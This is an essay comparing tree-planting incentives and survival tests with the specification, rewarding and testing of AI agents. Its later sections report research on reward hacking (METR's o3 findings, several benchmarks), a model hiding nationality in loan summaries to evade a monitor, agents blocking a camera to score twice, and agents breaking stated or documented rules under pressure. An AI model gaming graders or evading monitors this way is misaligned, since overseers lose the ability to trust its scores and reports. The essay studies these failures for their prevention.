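Suppose a forest department has money for one million seedlings and wants to help 12 hill villages that are short of firewood and fodder. The instruction "Plant one million trees" doesn't mention the villages. A support manager who asks an AI agent to "cut the backlog of support tickets" similarly leaves out the customers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a similar problem with vague instructions to coding agents, which must decide for themselves whether to act, on what, and how far to go. The table rewrites both instructions, with invented figures.

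| Part | Planting | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | More firewood and fodder for 12 villages, from native woodland | Customers get their problems solved |
| Place or scope | Up to 1,000 mapped hectares of open woodland, with 10 to 40% canopy cover | The 4,000 tickets about billing and passwords open on March 1 |
| Species or permitted actions | At least five native broadleaf species, none above 40% of the seedlings | Replies, password resets and refunds of up to $50 |
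| Excluded | Natural grassland, land above the treeline and land cleared of native forest in the past 20 years | Legal complaints, accounts under fraud review and any deletion of records |
| People affected | Villagers and herders, who must agree to the sites and keep their grazing routes | Customers, and the staff who take over difficult cases |
| Date | After ten years, at least half the planted area has more than 40% canopy cover | Thirty days after each reply, the customer's problem is still solved |
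| Must not worsen | The district's area of native forest and grassland, and villagers' access to fodder | Waiting times for new tickets, and customers' ability to reach a person |

One million seedlings is now a limit on spending rather than the goal. At 1,000 seedlings per hectare, a department that finds only 600 suitable hectares would plant 600,000 and keep the rest of the money. Excluding recently cleared land prevents owners from clearing land in order to plant it, as some did in Chile. The line about villagers and herders protects the planting as well as the people, because, as Rana and colleagues note, some people remove fences or light fires where plantations threaten their livelihoods.

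The support agent could cut the backlog by sending every customer a link to a help page and closing the ticket. If it closed 3,000 tickets this way and 1,200 of those customers wrote back, the backlog would fall to 1,000 and then rise to 2,200. The 30-day condition would catch those failures but could miss customers who had given up, so a member of staff should contact a sample of people who didn't write back.

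### When a shorter list works better

Writing and checking so many conditions is expensive, because the department would have to map the land, consult the villages and return after ten years. People can also satisfy a condition without serving its purpose. If the specification asked only for five species, a contractor could plant 96% pine and 1% of each of four others. In Sichuan, only about a quarter of the mixed forest had different species growing together. Most of the rest was separate stands planted by different households, and these might also satisfy a rule that asked only for "mixed forest".

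Even a long list will leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people writing contracts, who also struggle to turn everything they intend into workable terms. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that omissions could be disastrous in a very capable system. They consider a system that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes and knows its environment well enough to find the best plan. Under their conditions, a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what people want.

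A planting contractor or a support agent has far less power than that, so an omission is more likely to cause ordinary damage than catastrophe. But the argument still supports limiting what a system can do, rather than just adding more outcomes to its objective. Marklund and colleagues found that the right limit on capability can prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that employers should restrict employees' outside activities most where the main work is hard to measure and reward.

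Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave unchanged everything its objective doesn't mention, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard to do fully because nobody can list everything that should stay the same. The second is to let people revise the objective as the work proceeds, focusing on what matters most at each stage. In their model, this guarantees improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to respond.

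A few firm limits and regular human review therefore work best when mistakes are easy to recognise and reverse. The support agent could answer 50 tickets, then wait for someone to read the replies before continuing. Felling an old forest or deleting customer records is much harder to undo, so those actions need a firm ban in advance.

Reviewers also need relevant knowledge and enough freedom from quotas to stop the work. Most of the mangrove officers in Thailand and the Philippines approved of planting on mudflats, so a simple ban would have worked better than relying on their judgement.

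For an AI agent, the most important limits should appear in the instruction itself. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When pressed to keep going until they finished, the models broke the rule in 8.5% of runs if the user had stated it and in 43.6% if it appeared only in an internal document. They had nearly always seen the document's rule before breaking it. Part of the gap may be because the user's instruction also identified the items the rule protected.

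The results varied widely between models, from 1% to 90% for rules in documents, and the tasks gave agents no way to ask for permission. Even so, a manager who wants a $50 limit on refunds should state it in the task instead of relying on the staff handbook. The agents still broke about one in twelve of the rules that users stated directly, so the manager should also set the payment system to reject larger refunds.

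## Choosing what to reward

A specification can describe the right forest but omit which part of the work earns money. Many drives pay only for planting. In Zambia and Burkina Faso, researchers randomly assigned different payments to people growing trees, so they could attribute differences in tree survival to the payments.

### Subsidies and survival rewards in Zambia

In an experiment reported in *Technology adoption under uncertainty* (2020), Oliva, Jack and colleagues offered 1,314 Zambian cotton farmers 50 seedlings each of *Faidherbia albida*, a tree that fertilises the soil around it. The fertiliser takes seven to ten years to reach its full value, but most of the work comes in the first year. The researchers put that work at 2.4 hours per tree, or about $0.75 at local wages. They valued the future fertiliser at about $0.04 per tree, because they assumed that farmers heavily discount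 distant income. The carbon a tree would store over 30 years was worth about $17.76 to the rest of the world. Outsiders therefore had good reason to pay farmers to look after trees that the farmers had little private reason to tend.

The experiment varied two payments. The seedlings cost 12,000 kwacha (about $2.60, or a day's farm wage), and a subsidy covered none, a third, two-thirds or all of that price. Each farmer also drew a scratch card that set a reward, from nothing to 150,000 kwacha (about $32), for having at least 35 living trees a year later. The fee everyone received for attending the training was enough to buy the seedlings, so a shortage of cash should not have affected the decision to take them.

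As the subsidy increased, the share of farmers who took seedlings rose from 71% at full price to 76%, 86% and finally 97% when the seedlings were free. But only 25% of those who took seedlings had 35 living trees a year later, and 36% had none. Among farmers who got their seedlings free, 22% had 35 living trees, compared with 26% of those who paid full price, and the researchers found no significant effect of the subsidy on survival.

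Larger rewards did raise survival. The table covers farmers who took the seedlings, and its last column comes from multiplying the researchers' averages.

| Reward for 35 living trees | Reached 35 trees | Had no living trees | Average living trees, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 49% | 11 |
| Up to 70,000 kwacha (about $15) | 21% | 40% | 15 |
| 70,000 to 150,000 kwacha | 32% | 30% | 21 |

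Two-thirds of the farmers offered the larger rewards still missed the threshold, perhaps partly because the rewards were too small. At $0.75 of labour per tree, keeping 35 trees alive would cost about $26, which only the highest rewards covered.

The same averages imply that the subsidies still led to more living trees, about 16 for each farmer offered free seedlings compared with 12 for each farmer offered them at full price. This was because more farmers had seedlings, even though each seedling was no more likely to live. A sponsor who wants many farms to have a few trees each might still choose a subsidy.

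Charging for seedlings didn't select the farmers who would look after them. Oliva and colleagues attribute this to what farmers didn't yet know when they took the seedlings. A relative might later fall ill or another crop might need attention, and the farmer could abandon the trees without penalty.

Suppose the reward is $30 and the year's care will cost either $10 or $40, with equal probability. A farmer who had to commit in advance would gain $5 on average. A farmer who can wait to learn the cost will earn $20 if it is low and give up if it is high, for an average gain of $10. Paying $2.60 for the seedlings therefore makes sense, even though half of the farmers who do so will abandon their trees. In the study's model, 68% of farmers grew a different number of trees than they would have committed to at the start.

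About half of the farmers learned the size of their reward only after deciding whether to take the seedlings. The reward affected them and the other farmers similarly, which suggests it worked by getting farmers to do more rather than by attracting those already likely to succeed. Where rewards were larger, inspectors also found more signs of watering and, less certainly, of weeding. J-PAL's *The Timing and Effectiveness of Subsidies for Agricultural Technology Adoption in Zambia* concludes that rewards for later care may work better than subsidies when future costs are very uncertain.

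### Even or stepped payments in Burkina Faso

The Zambian reward was all or nothing. A farmer with 34 living trees earned nothing, and one with 50 earned no more than one with 35. *Incentivizing Conservation of de facto Community-Owned Forests* (van Soest, Adjognon and van der Heijden, 2021) compared two payment schemes in Burkina Faso, one that rose in steps and one that rose evenly.

Groups of five villagers each looked after about 500 newly planted trees for nine months. Half of the groups received 300 CFA francs (about $0.53) for every tree alive at the end. The other half received about $239 if at least 400 trees were alive. Their payment fell by about $53 for each threshold they missed, and the thresholds were 400, 300, 200 and 100 living trees. In both schemes, the five members split the money equally, however much each had worked.

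A group with 250 living trees would earn about $133 under either scheme. If 40 of those trees died, the even payment would fall to about $112 but the stepped payment would stay the same. If another 11 died, leaving 199, the even payment would fall to about $106 and the stepped payment to $80.

Earlier economic models predicted that stepped payments would do at least as well as even payments. Under even payments, a villager who saves a tree earns only $0.10 from it, because the other four members share the rest, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. Under stepped payments, the death of a single tree at the threshold costs every member nearly $11. But van Soest and colleagues showed that stepped payments could do worse if luck had a large enough influence on how many trees survived.

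Stepped payments did worse than even payments in the experiment. According to the Climate Investment Funds, which supported the project, 30% of the trees were alive at the end under stepped payments, compared with 38% under even payments. If the two schemes were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The evidence is stronger for trees in good health, at 24% under stepped payments and 33% under even payments, a gap that chance would produce 2% of the time.

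A likely explanation is that the groups on stepped payments couldn't tell how close they were to a threshold, because the climate is harsh and the project had no money for a count partway through. If they had been able to aim for a threshold, many would have finished just above one, but only 33% of the plots with stepped payments did, compared with 39% of those with even payments. Poor cooperation doesn't seem to be the reason, since the groups on stepped payments reported more equal effort, more trust and slightly more meetings, although some of these differences were not statistically significant.

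The researchers tested this explanation on 128 students, who worked in groups to catch balls falling down a screen. When the students knew how many balls their group had left, stepped payments helped sustain their effort into the second round. Without that information, effort fell faster under stepped payments. Average effort over the whole game was about the same under both schemes, so the laboratory evidence is only suggestive.

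All the groups in Burkina Faso received some payment for survival, so the experiment can't show how much paying for survival helped. The Zambian experiment is better evidence on that point because some farmers drew a reward of zero.

### Who bears the cost of a drought

An invented example shows why a sponsor might pay for survival and why a contractor might refuse the deal. Planting a seedling costs the contractor $0.60. Caring for it costs another $0.50 and raises the survival rate from 20% to 70%.

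If the sponsor pays $1.00 per seedling planted, the contractor makes a profit of $0.40 on each seedling by skipping care and would lose $0.10 by providing it. The contractor skips it, and each surviving tree costs the sponsor $5.00. If the sponsor instead pays $2.00 per surviving tree, a contractor who skips care can expect to receive $0.40 per seedling planted and lose $0.20. Providing care raises the expected income to $1.40, for a profit of $0.30. The contractor provides care, and each surviving tree costs the sponsor $2.00.

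Now suppose a drought halves survival. With care, only 35% of the trees live, so the contractor receives $0.70 per seedling after spending $1.10, a loss of $0.40. The sponsor still pays $2.00 per survivor. If p is the probability of drought, the contractor's expected profit per seedling is

0.30(1 − p) − 0.40p = 0.30 − 0.70p

which reaches zero when p is about 43%. Most contractors would want a higher price well before that point. At a drought risk of 30%, a firm that plants 100,000 seedlings can expect to make $9,000 but has a three in ten chance of losing $40,000. It must also wait for its money while the trees grow.

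The sponsor could share the risk by paying $0.40 per seedling planted and $1.40 per survivor. The table compares the three contracts.

| | $1.00 per seedling, no care | $2.00 per survivor, with care | $0.40 per seedling and $1.40 per survivor, with care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's profit per seedling, ordinary year | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.28 |
| Contractor's profit per seedling, drought | $0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.21 |
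| Sponsor's cost per survivor, ordinary year | $5.00 | $2.00 | $1.97 |
| Sponsor's cost per survivor, drought | $10.00 | $2.00 | $2.54 |

The mixed contract still rewards care, because a contractor who skipped that care would earn only $0.08 per seedling in an ordinary year. The contract also nearly halves the contractor's loss in a drought.

Neither contract that pays for survival guarantees that the contractor will care for the trees during a drought, when care saves an extra 25 trees in every 100. At $2.00 per survivor, the contractor earns $50 for those 25 trees, which is exactly what the care costs. The mixed contract pays only $35 for them, so a contractor who could see the drought coming would plant the trees and then abandon them, much as many Zambian farmers did when their circumstances changed.

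### Rewarding results or steps

A sponsor could also pay for care. If the sponsor paid $1.20 for each seedling planted and tended, the contractor in the example would make a $0.10 profit on each one, whatever the weather. Each surviving tree would cost the sponsor $1.71 in an ordinary year and $3.43 in a drought. But this works only if an inspector can recognise useful care.

Paying attention to the steps may help even without extra money. In Zambia, the researchers randomly chose a fifth of the farmers for short visits every two weeks. Visitors asked about their work but gave no advice. Innovations for Poverty Action (2013), which ran the fieldwork, reported that tree survival was significantly higher than average among the visited farmers, and that many felt proud of the attention.

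AI developers face a similar choice. Outcome-based reward depends only on the result, while process-based feedback scores the steps before anyone knows the result. Suppose a model has to find the area of a square field with sides of four metres, and it adds up the four sides and answers 16. The number is right only because this field's perimeter in metres happens to equal its area in square metres. A grader that sees only the answer gives full marks, and training strengthens a method that will fail on almost any other field. A grader that reads the working would catch the mistake.

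Reading every step takes more work than checking an answer, and a grader can reject a sound method because it looks unfamiliar. Outcome-based reward therefore suits tasks where the result is easy to verify and hard to fake, such as winning a game of chess.

Developers must also decide whether partly successful work should earn any reward. An all-or-nothing grader rewards only work that passes every check, while partial credit rises with the number of checks passed. The library software that crashed on leap days passed 59 of its 60 checks before anyone repaired it, so under partial credit an agent that did nothing would score 98%.

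All-or-nothing scoring avoids that problem but can leave the training algorithm with little to learn from. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing and the model makes eight attempts, all eight will fail about 92% of the time and receive the same score, even if some came closer than others. The groups in Burkina Faso had a similar problem, since they didn't know whether they were near a threshold. All-or-nothing scoring can also encourage cheating. If a task is so hard that only cheating attempts ever pass, training will strengthen only cheating.

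### How often AI systems exploit their graders

Several groups have measured how often AI systems seek a high score without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model did this in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of mainly software tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program, although those tasks may also have been harder.

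The model often seemed to know what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Asking it to use only the methods the designer intended didn't help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that on one task METR found reward hacking in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% of runs with that request. METR ran each version 20 times, so the increase amounts to three runs and could be chance.

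METR knew of only one case of a person cheating on its tests in the same way, even though people were paid more for higher scores. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

Later studies have found very different rates of cheating. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose developer relied unusually heavily on reinforcement learning. *SpecBench* (2026) reports rates of roughly 70 to 84% for three models on tasks that involve writing faster code for graphics chips, and an average of 44% on a set of optimisation problems. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0% in the first study and 84% on the graphics-chip tasks in the second. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single rate unless they also know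 the task, the grader and what the researchers counted as cheating. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

*SpecBench* also reports that the gap between the measured score and the real one widened as agents took more steps. One version of an intervention called retrospection reduced reward hacking on the graphics-chip tasks from 78.5% to 59.1% but increased it on the optimisation problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

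METR warns that penalising cheating detected during training may teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. It suggests using the detector to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them. METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 relatively harmless, partly because the model openly described what it was doing. A penalty could lead a model to stop doing so.

Cheating by more capable systems may be harder to catch. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 warning by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, that AI agents may learn to seem good to their evaluators without being good. Because o3 cheated so openly, METR's rates are weak evidence of how often a more capable system could deceive its evaluators.

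### The case against rewarding distant outcomes

The tree experiments support moving the reward closer to the outcome. With AI, this can create a new danger, because a system rewarded only for a distant result may learn a long plan that works for reasons its overseers can't follow.

In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Surprising moves are safe to reward in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a proxy for the goal, a plan the overseer can't understand could be brilliant or could exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

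Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a training method that gives up some of these surprising plans. They call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at time t that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards,

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

where T is the end of the task. (Some versions give later rewards less weight.) MONA favours the action that maximises

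r(t) + A(t)

where A(t) is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step in advance. It gains nothing from an early step whose only benefit is to make a later score easier to obtain.

Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then write the program. The grader gives correct tests 0.9, whether thorough or trivial. The agent's program then passes all of the trivial tests, for 1.0, but only 60% of the thorough ones, for 0.6. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because the total reward is 1.9 with them and 1.5 with thorough ones. Under MONA, the reward for the first step is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

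Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with a small Gemini language model. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, and its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. Under MONA, it received a lower training score but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve.

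A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

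The last experiment was a grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's published data, that agents exploited the camera 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, where they did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

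These experiments show that MONA can work where researchers have built in a known trap. They don't show how well it would work on months of office work or research, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the longer task was a toy game.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans that its overseer can't appreciate in advance, and AlphaGo's famous move would probably have been one of them. In the loan experiment, the MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, but lower than the model that cheated. That loss was desirable, but in other tasks MONA could miss a better drug or a cheaper design. When Farquhar and colleagues published the method in January 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and to save MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

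### Approval is a proxy too

The overseer's approval, like a count of seedlings, is a proxy for the outcome, and it can be wrong. If the mangrove officers who favoured planting on mudflats had trained an AI planner by approving its steps, the planner would have learned to plant there too. Rewarding it for trees alive after three years could have corrected that mistake.

MONA also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the grader in a single step. An agent could still add a line to the library software that handles only the date in the new check, or win approval with one flattering answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single bad step is usually easier to catch than a plan spread over many steps, provided that each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

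Showing the overseer what happens next, in order to improve the approval, can bring back the original problem. In a version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to hide nationality in the summary again, because doing so influenced the copy.

The designer therefore has to choose how much the approval depends on results. If it depends only on the overseer's understanding, the system inherits the overseer's mistakes. The more it depends on results, the more MONA resembles ordinary training. An overseer can still learn from results elsewhere. A forester could study old mangrove sites, discover that planting on mudflats fails, and stop approving plans to plant there, without rewarding the planner for the outcome of each plan.

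Nobody yet knows how well this would work with the imperfect approval available in practice. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid game with predictions from a trained model. The best version never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This doesn't show that learned approval must fail, because the low success rate probably reflects too little training. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agents may also have had too little training to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

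### How a model differs from a contractor

A badly chosen reward often leads a planting contractor to neglect part of the job. In the invented example, a contractor paid per seedling skips care because care costs money. People also exploit rules more actively, as some Chilean landowners did when they cleared native forest to get around the rules on subsidies. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores highest, so it can find a flaw that nobody was looking for, and a developer should expect a model in training to explore a weak measure more thoroughly than most contractors would.

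Risk also affects contractors and models differently. A small firm might refuse a contract that would be profitable on average because one drought could bankrupt it. Training usually maximises average reward, so a one in a hundred chance of 100 points is worth as much as one point for certain. A developer therefore doesn't need to offer a model extra reward for accepting an uncertain outcome, although chance variation in the reward makes training take more attempts. But the model may learn to gamble where a cautious contractor would not, unless the reward penalises losses heavily enough.

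The most important difference is that a reward changes the model, so a habit may persist after the reward stops. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so it had probably learned to cheat during training.

Such habits can also spread to other models. MIRI describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in April 2026, in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it began to mention them more often. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, and several of its models came to mention the creatures excessively. Correcting the reward model would not have removed the habit from models that had already learned it.

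## Writing the acceptance test

A sponsor who decides to pay for living trees must still say how an inspector will count them. The result can depend on how that rule is worded, how many trees the inspector checks, and where those trees stand. People who accept work from AI systems face similar choices, and several audits have measured how often their tests pass bad work or fail good work.

### What a survival test has to define

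Suppose a contractor plants 10,000 seedlings, and two years later 5,000 of them are healthy. The sponsor wanted at least 70% alive by then, so the plantation has failed. The table uses invented figures to show six loose rules that would each let it pass.

| Choice | Loose rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as alive | Any stem still standing | 2,000 leafless stems join the healthy trees: 70% |
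| Denominator | Only trees that survived the first year | The contractor leaves out 3,000 trees that died in that year: 5,000 of 7,000, or 71% |
| Replacements | Every living tree on the site counts | The contractor plants 2,500 new seedlings just before the count: 75% |
| Date | Three months after planting | 8,500 seedlings are still alive: 85% |
| Sample | Trees within 50 metres of the road | The water truck stops there, and 80% are alive |
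| Pass mark | Half the trees | 50% |

Some of these rules have legitimate uses. Many healthy trees drop their leaves in a dry season, so a rule that counts only trees with leaves would reject successful plantings. An inspector could instead look for new growth since the previous year, which a dying stem is unlikely to have.

The safest denominator for a survival rate is the number of seedlings the sponsor paid for, because nobody can change it once trees start to die. Someone has to record that number on planting day. On the worst mudflats in Thailand and the Philippines, Wodehouse and Rayment had to estimate it from the planters' memory of the boundary of the planted area.

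Replacements are harder to judge because they do add trees. If the replacements in the example die at the same rate as the original seedlings, 1,250 of them will reach the age of two. In total, 6,250 of the contractor's 12,500 seedlings will then have survived for two years, which is still 50%. A sponsor who wants to know how well the contractor works should look at that percentage, while one who only needs 6,000 trees might be satisfied with the total. The inspector should therefore record each tree's planting year and report the replacements separately.

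The date of the survival count alone can decide whether a site passes. If the test requires 70% of saplings to be alive, a typical site in the Asian study by Banin and colleagues would pass after one year, with 82% alive, and fail after five, with 56%.

Small concessions also add up. If the inspector counts 600 leafless stems as living, leaves out 700 early deaths and accepts 1,000 replacements, the inspector will record 6,600 living trees out of 9,300, or 71%, for the failed plantation. Each concession might sound reasonable, so the sponsor should decide whether to allow each one before planting begins.

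### How many trees to check

Counting every tree is expensive, so inspectors check a sample. Suppose the rule is to check 50 trees and accept the plantation if at least 35 are alive. If the inspector picks the trees at random from the whole site, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 35 to k = 50

where p is the true survival rate and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k trees from 50.

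A bad plantation with 60% survival will have 30 living trees in the sample on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The sample will have 35 or more living trees about 10% of the time. If the plantation is good, with 80% survival, the sample will have fewer than 35 about 3% of the time.

Raising the pass mark makes the bad plantation less likely to pass but the good one more likely to fail. If the sponsor required 38 living trees, the bad plantation would pass about 1% of the time, but the good one would fail 19% of the time. A larger sample reduces both errors. With 100 trees and a pass mark of 70, the bad plantation would pass about 2.5% of the time and the good one would fail less than 1%.

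These figures assume that the fate of one tree reveals nothing about the next. In practice, inspectors save walking by checking trees in plots, and neighbouring trees share the same soil, water and goats. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if neighbours live or die independently and 1 if a whole plot always lives or dies together. When n trees stand in plots of m, the sample is worth about

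n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trees. For 50 trees in five plots of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, that is 50 / 3.7, or about 14 trees.

The inspector still counts 50 trees, but the standard deviation rises from 3.5 to about 6.7. The bad plantation now passes roughly a quarter of the time, and the good one fails about one time in six. Spreading the 50 trees over 25 plots of two would give as much information as about 38 independent trees and cut the bad plantation's chance of passing to about 13%. The sponsor would pay only for the extra walking.

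Automatic checks on software can likewise miss the same faults. Suppose an AI agent's repair contains a fault, and each of 50 checks has a 10% chance of catching it. If the checks are independent, at least one will catch the fault 99.5% of the time. If they instead fall into five independent groups of ten, and the checks in each group rest on the same assumption, so that all ten catch the fault or all ten miss it, the chance falls to 41%.

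In the library example, all 60 checks could run with the computer's clock set to 2024. Another 60 written the same way would still miss the crash in 2028. The formula for trees doesn't apply exactly, because programmers don't draw their checks at random from all the conditions the software will run under, and they usually require it to pass every check. But the remedy is similar. A few checks by someone with different assumptions, such as a librarian trying to issue cards on odd dates, can be more useful than dozens more from the original programmer.

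### Survival targets in Bhopal and Kenya

In September 2026, India's National Green Tribunal, a court for environmental cases, ordered authorities in Bhopal to replace every sapling that had died in the previous five years and ensure 100% survival. Free Press Journal's *Plantation Failure* (2026) reported that the tribunal gave them 30 days to submit a status report. The saplings were meant to make up for felled trees, but the tribunal found that very few of those planted by the city and the forest department were alive, and said that the lack of maintenance had left the environment with a net loss.

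The order makes neglect more expensive because a department must now pay to replace the trees it lets die. But the cheapest way to have no dead saplings at an inspection is to replace them shortly before it. A site could then have 100% survival even if every tree had been planted within the past month. If nobody waters the new saplings either, the department will have to replace them again.

No large plantation can keep every tree alive. Even if each sapling had a 99% chance of living, about 800 out of 80,000 would die. A 100% target also fails an official who keeps 90% alive along with one who keeps 10% alive, which gives both a reason to misreport. The easiest way to avoid deaths is to plant nothing. The forest department planted nothing in the 2026 monsoon, although it had received the money in 2025. The target didn't cause this, because the September order came later, but a survival rate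 would not have revealed it.

According to Free Press Journal's *80,000 Saplings Under NGT Scanner In Bhopal; Five-Year Plantation Fund Report Sought* (2026), the tribunal asked for better evidence at its next hearing: survival data, spending records and geotagged photographs for 70,000 saplings in one subdistrict and 10,000 along roads. Separate figures for each site would show where trees are dying, but the tribunal would also need planting dates, because a photograph of a living sapling doesn't show whether it is the original or a replacement. A more workable order might require that, by 2031, at least 70% of the planting spots hold a living tree at least three years old. A replacement would then count as much as an original, provided it was planted early enough to be three years old at the inspection.

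In 2026, Kenya's campaign to grow 15 billion trees also began putting survival ahead of planting numbers, according to Njaaga in *Tree survival takes focus as PS Mugambi projects Sh450bn will reach communities*. The results this rewards depend on whether officials measure the survival rate or the number of survivors. If one county plants a million seedlings and half live, it has 500,000 living trees. If another plants 100,000 and 90% live, it has a better survival rate but only 90,000 living trees.

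Ranking counties by survival rate would encourage them to plant less and to choose the easiest land. Ranking them by the number of living trees would encourage crowded planting and hardy species that villagers may not want. Either measure would be better than counting seedlings, because a county could no longer succeed by planting trees that die in the first dry season. Counting living trees at least three years old, on mapped sites with a density limit, would avoid most of these problems.

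### Tests that fail good code

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects, became a standard test of AI coding after its release in August 2024. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, but not the tests its repair must pass. Some of these tests failed on the faulty code, and older ones check that everything else still works.

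To build the set, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed the ones they found unfair. The research group Epoch AI was once confident that only 5 to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That percentage applies only to the hard problems OpenAI selected, but even if all the others were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, would be flawed.

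In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that didn't matter. One test checked for a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had asked for. For example, the tests for one problem checked all three faults that the original repair had fixed, but the description given to the model included only one.

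Unfair tests become more misleading when the answers are public. OpenAI found that, for some problems, every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description. On one problem, the tests required an option that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. A model that had never seen the project could write a sensible repair and fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

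OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Tests that pass bad code

The February audit examined problems that a strong model kept failing, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work. METR (2026) looked for tests that accept bad work, starting with AI repairs that had passed. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

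The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score anyone could expect. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI changes that pass those tests.

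The maintainers refused some changes for their style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original fault. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may differ for current systems.

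An earlier METR comparison used only 18 tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers, but its tasks were much larger. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. The strongest evidence is therefore about small repairs. A test can miss more problems in a larger change, so the gap could well be wider for the long tasks people now give to agents.

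METR also had maintainers look at repairs that had failed the tests, and they found that the tests had rejected valid work for only one of 27 problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI deliberately chose suspicious problems. A sponsor needs to check some work that failed and some that passed, because failures mostly reveal tests that are too strict and passes can reveal only tests that are too lenient.

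Sometimes an acceptance test contradicts the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tests so that a model could pass only by disobeying its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one changed expected answer and 54% of those with an added contradictory check. On short, self-contained programming problems with one changed answer, the rate was 2.9%. When GPT-5 could stop and ask for a person's help, the 54% fell to 9%. An acceptance test should therefore include a way to report that the test is wrong.

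### Broader judgements of quality

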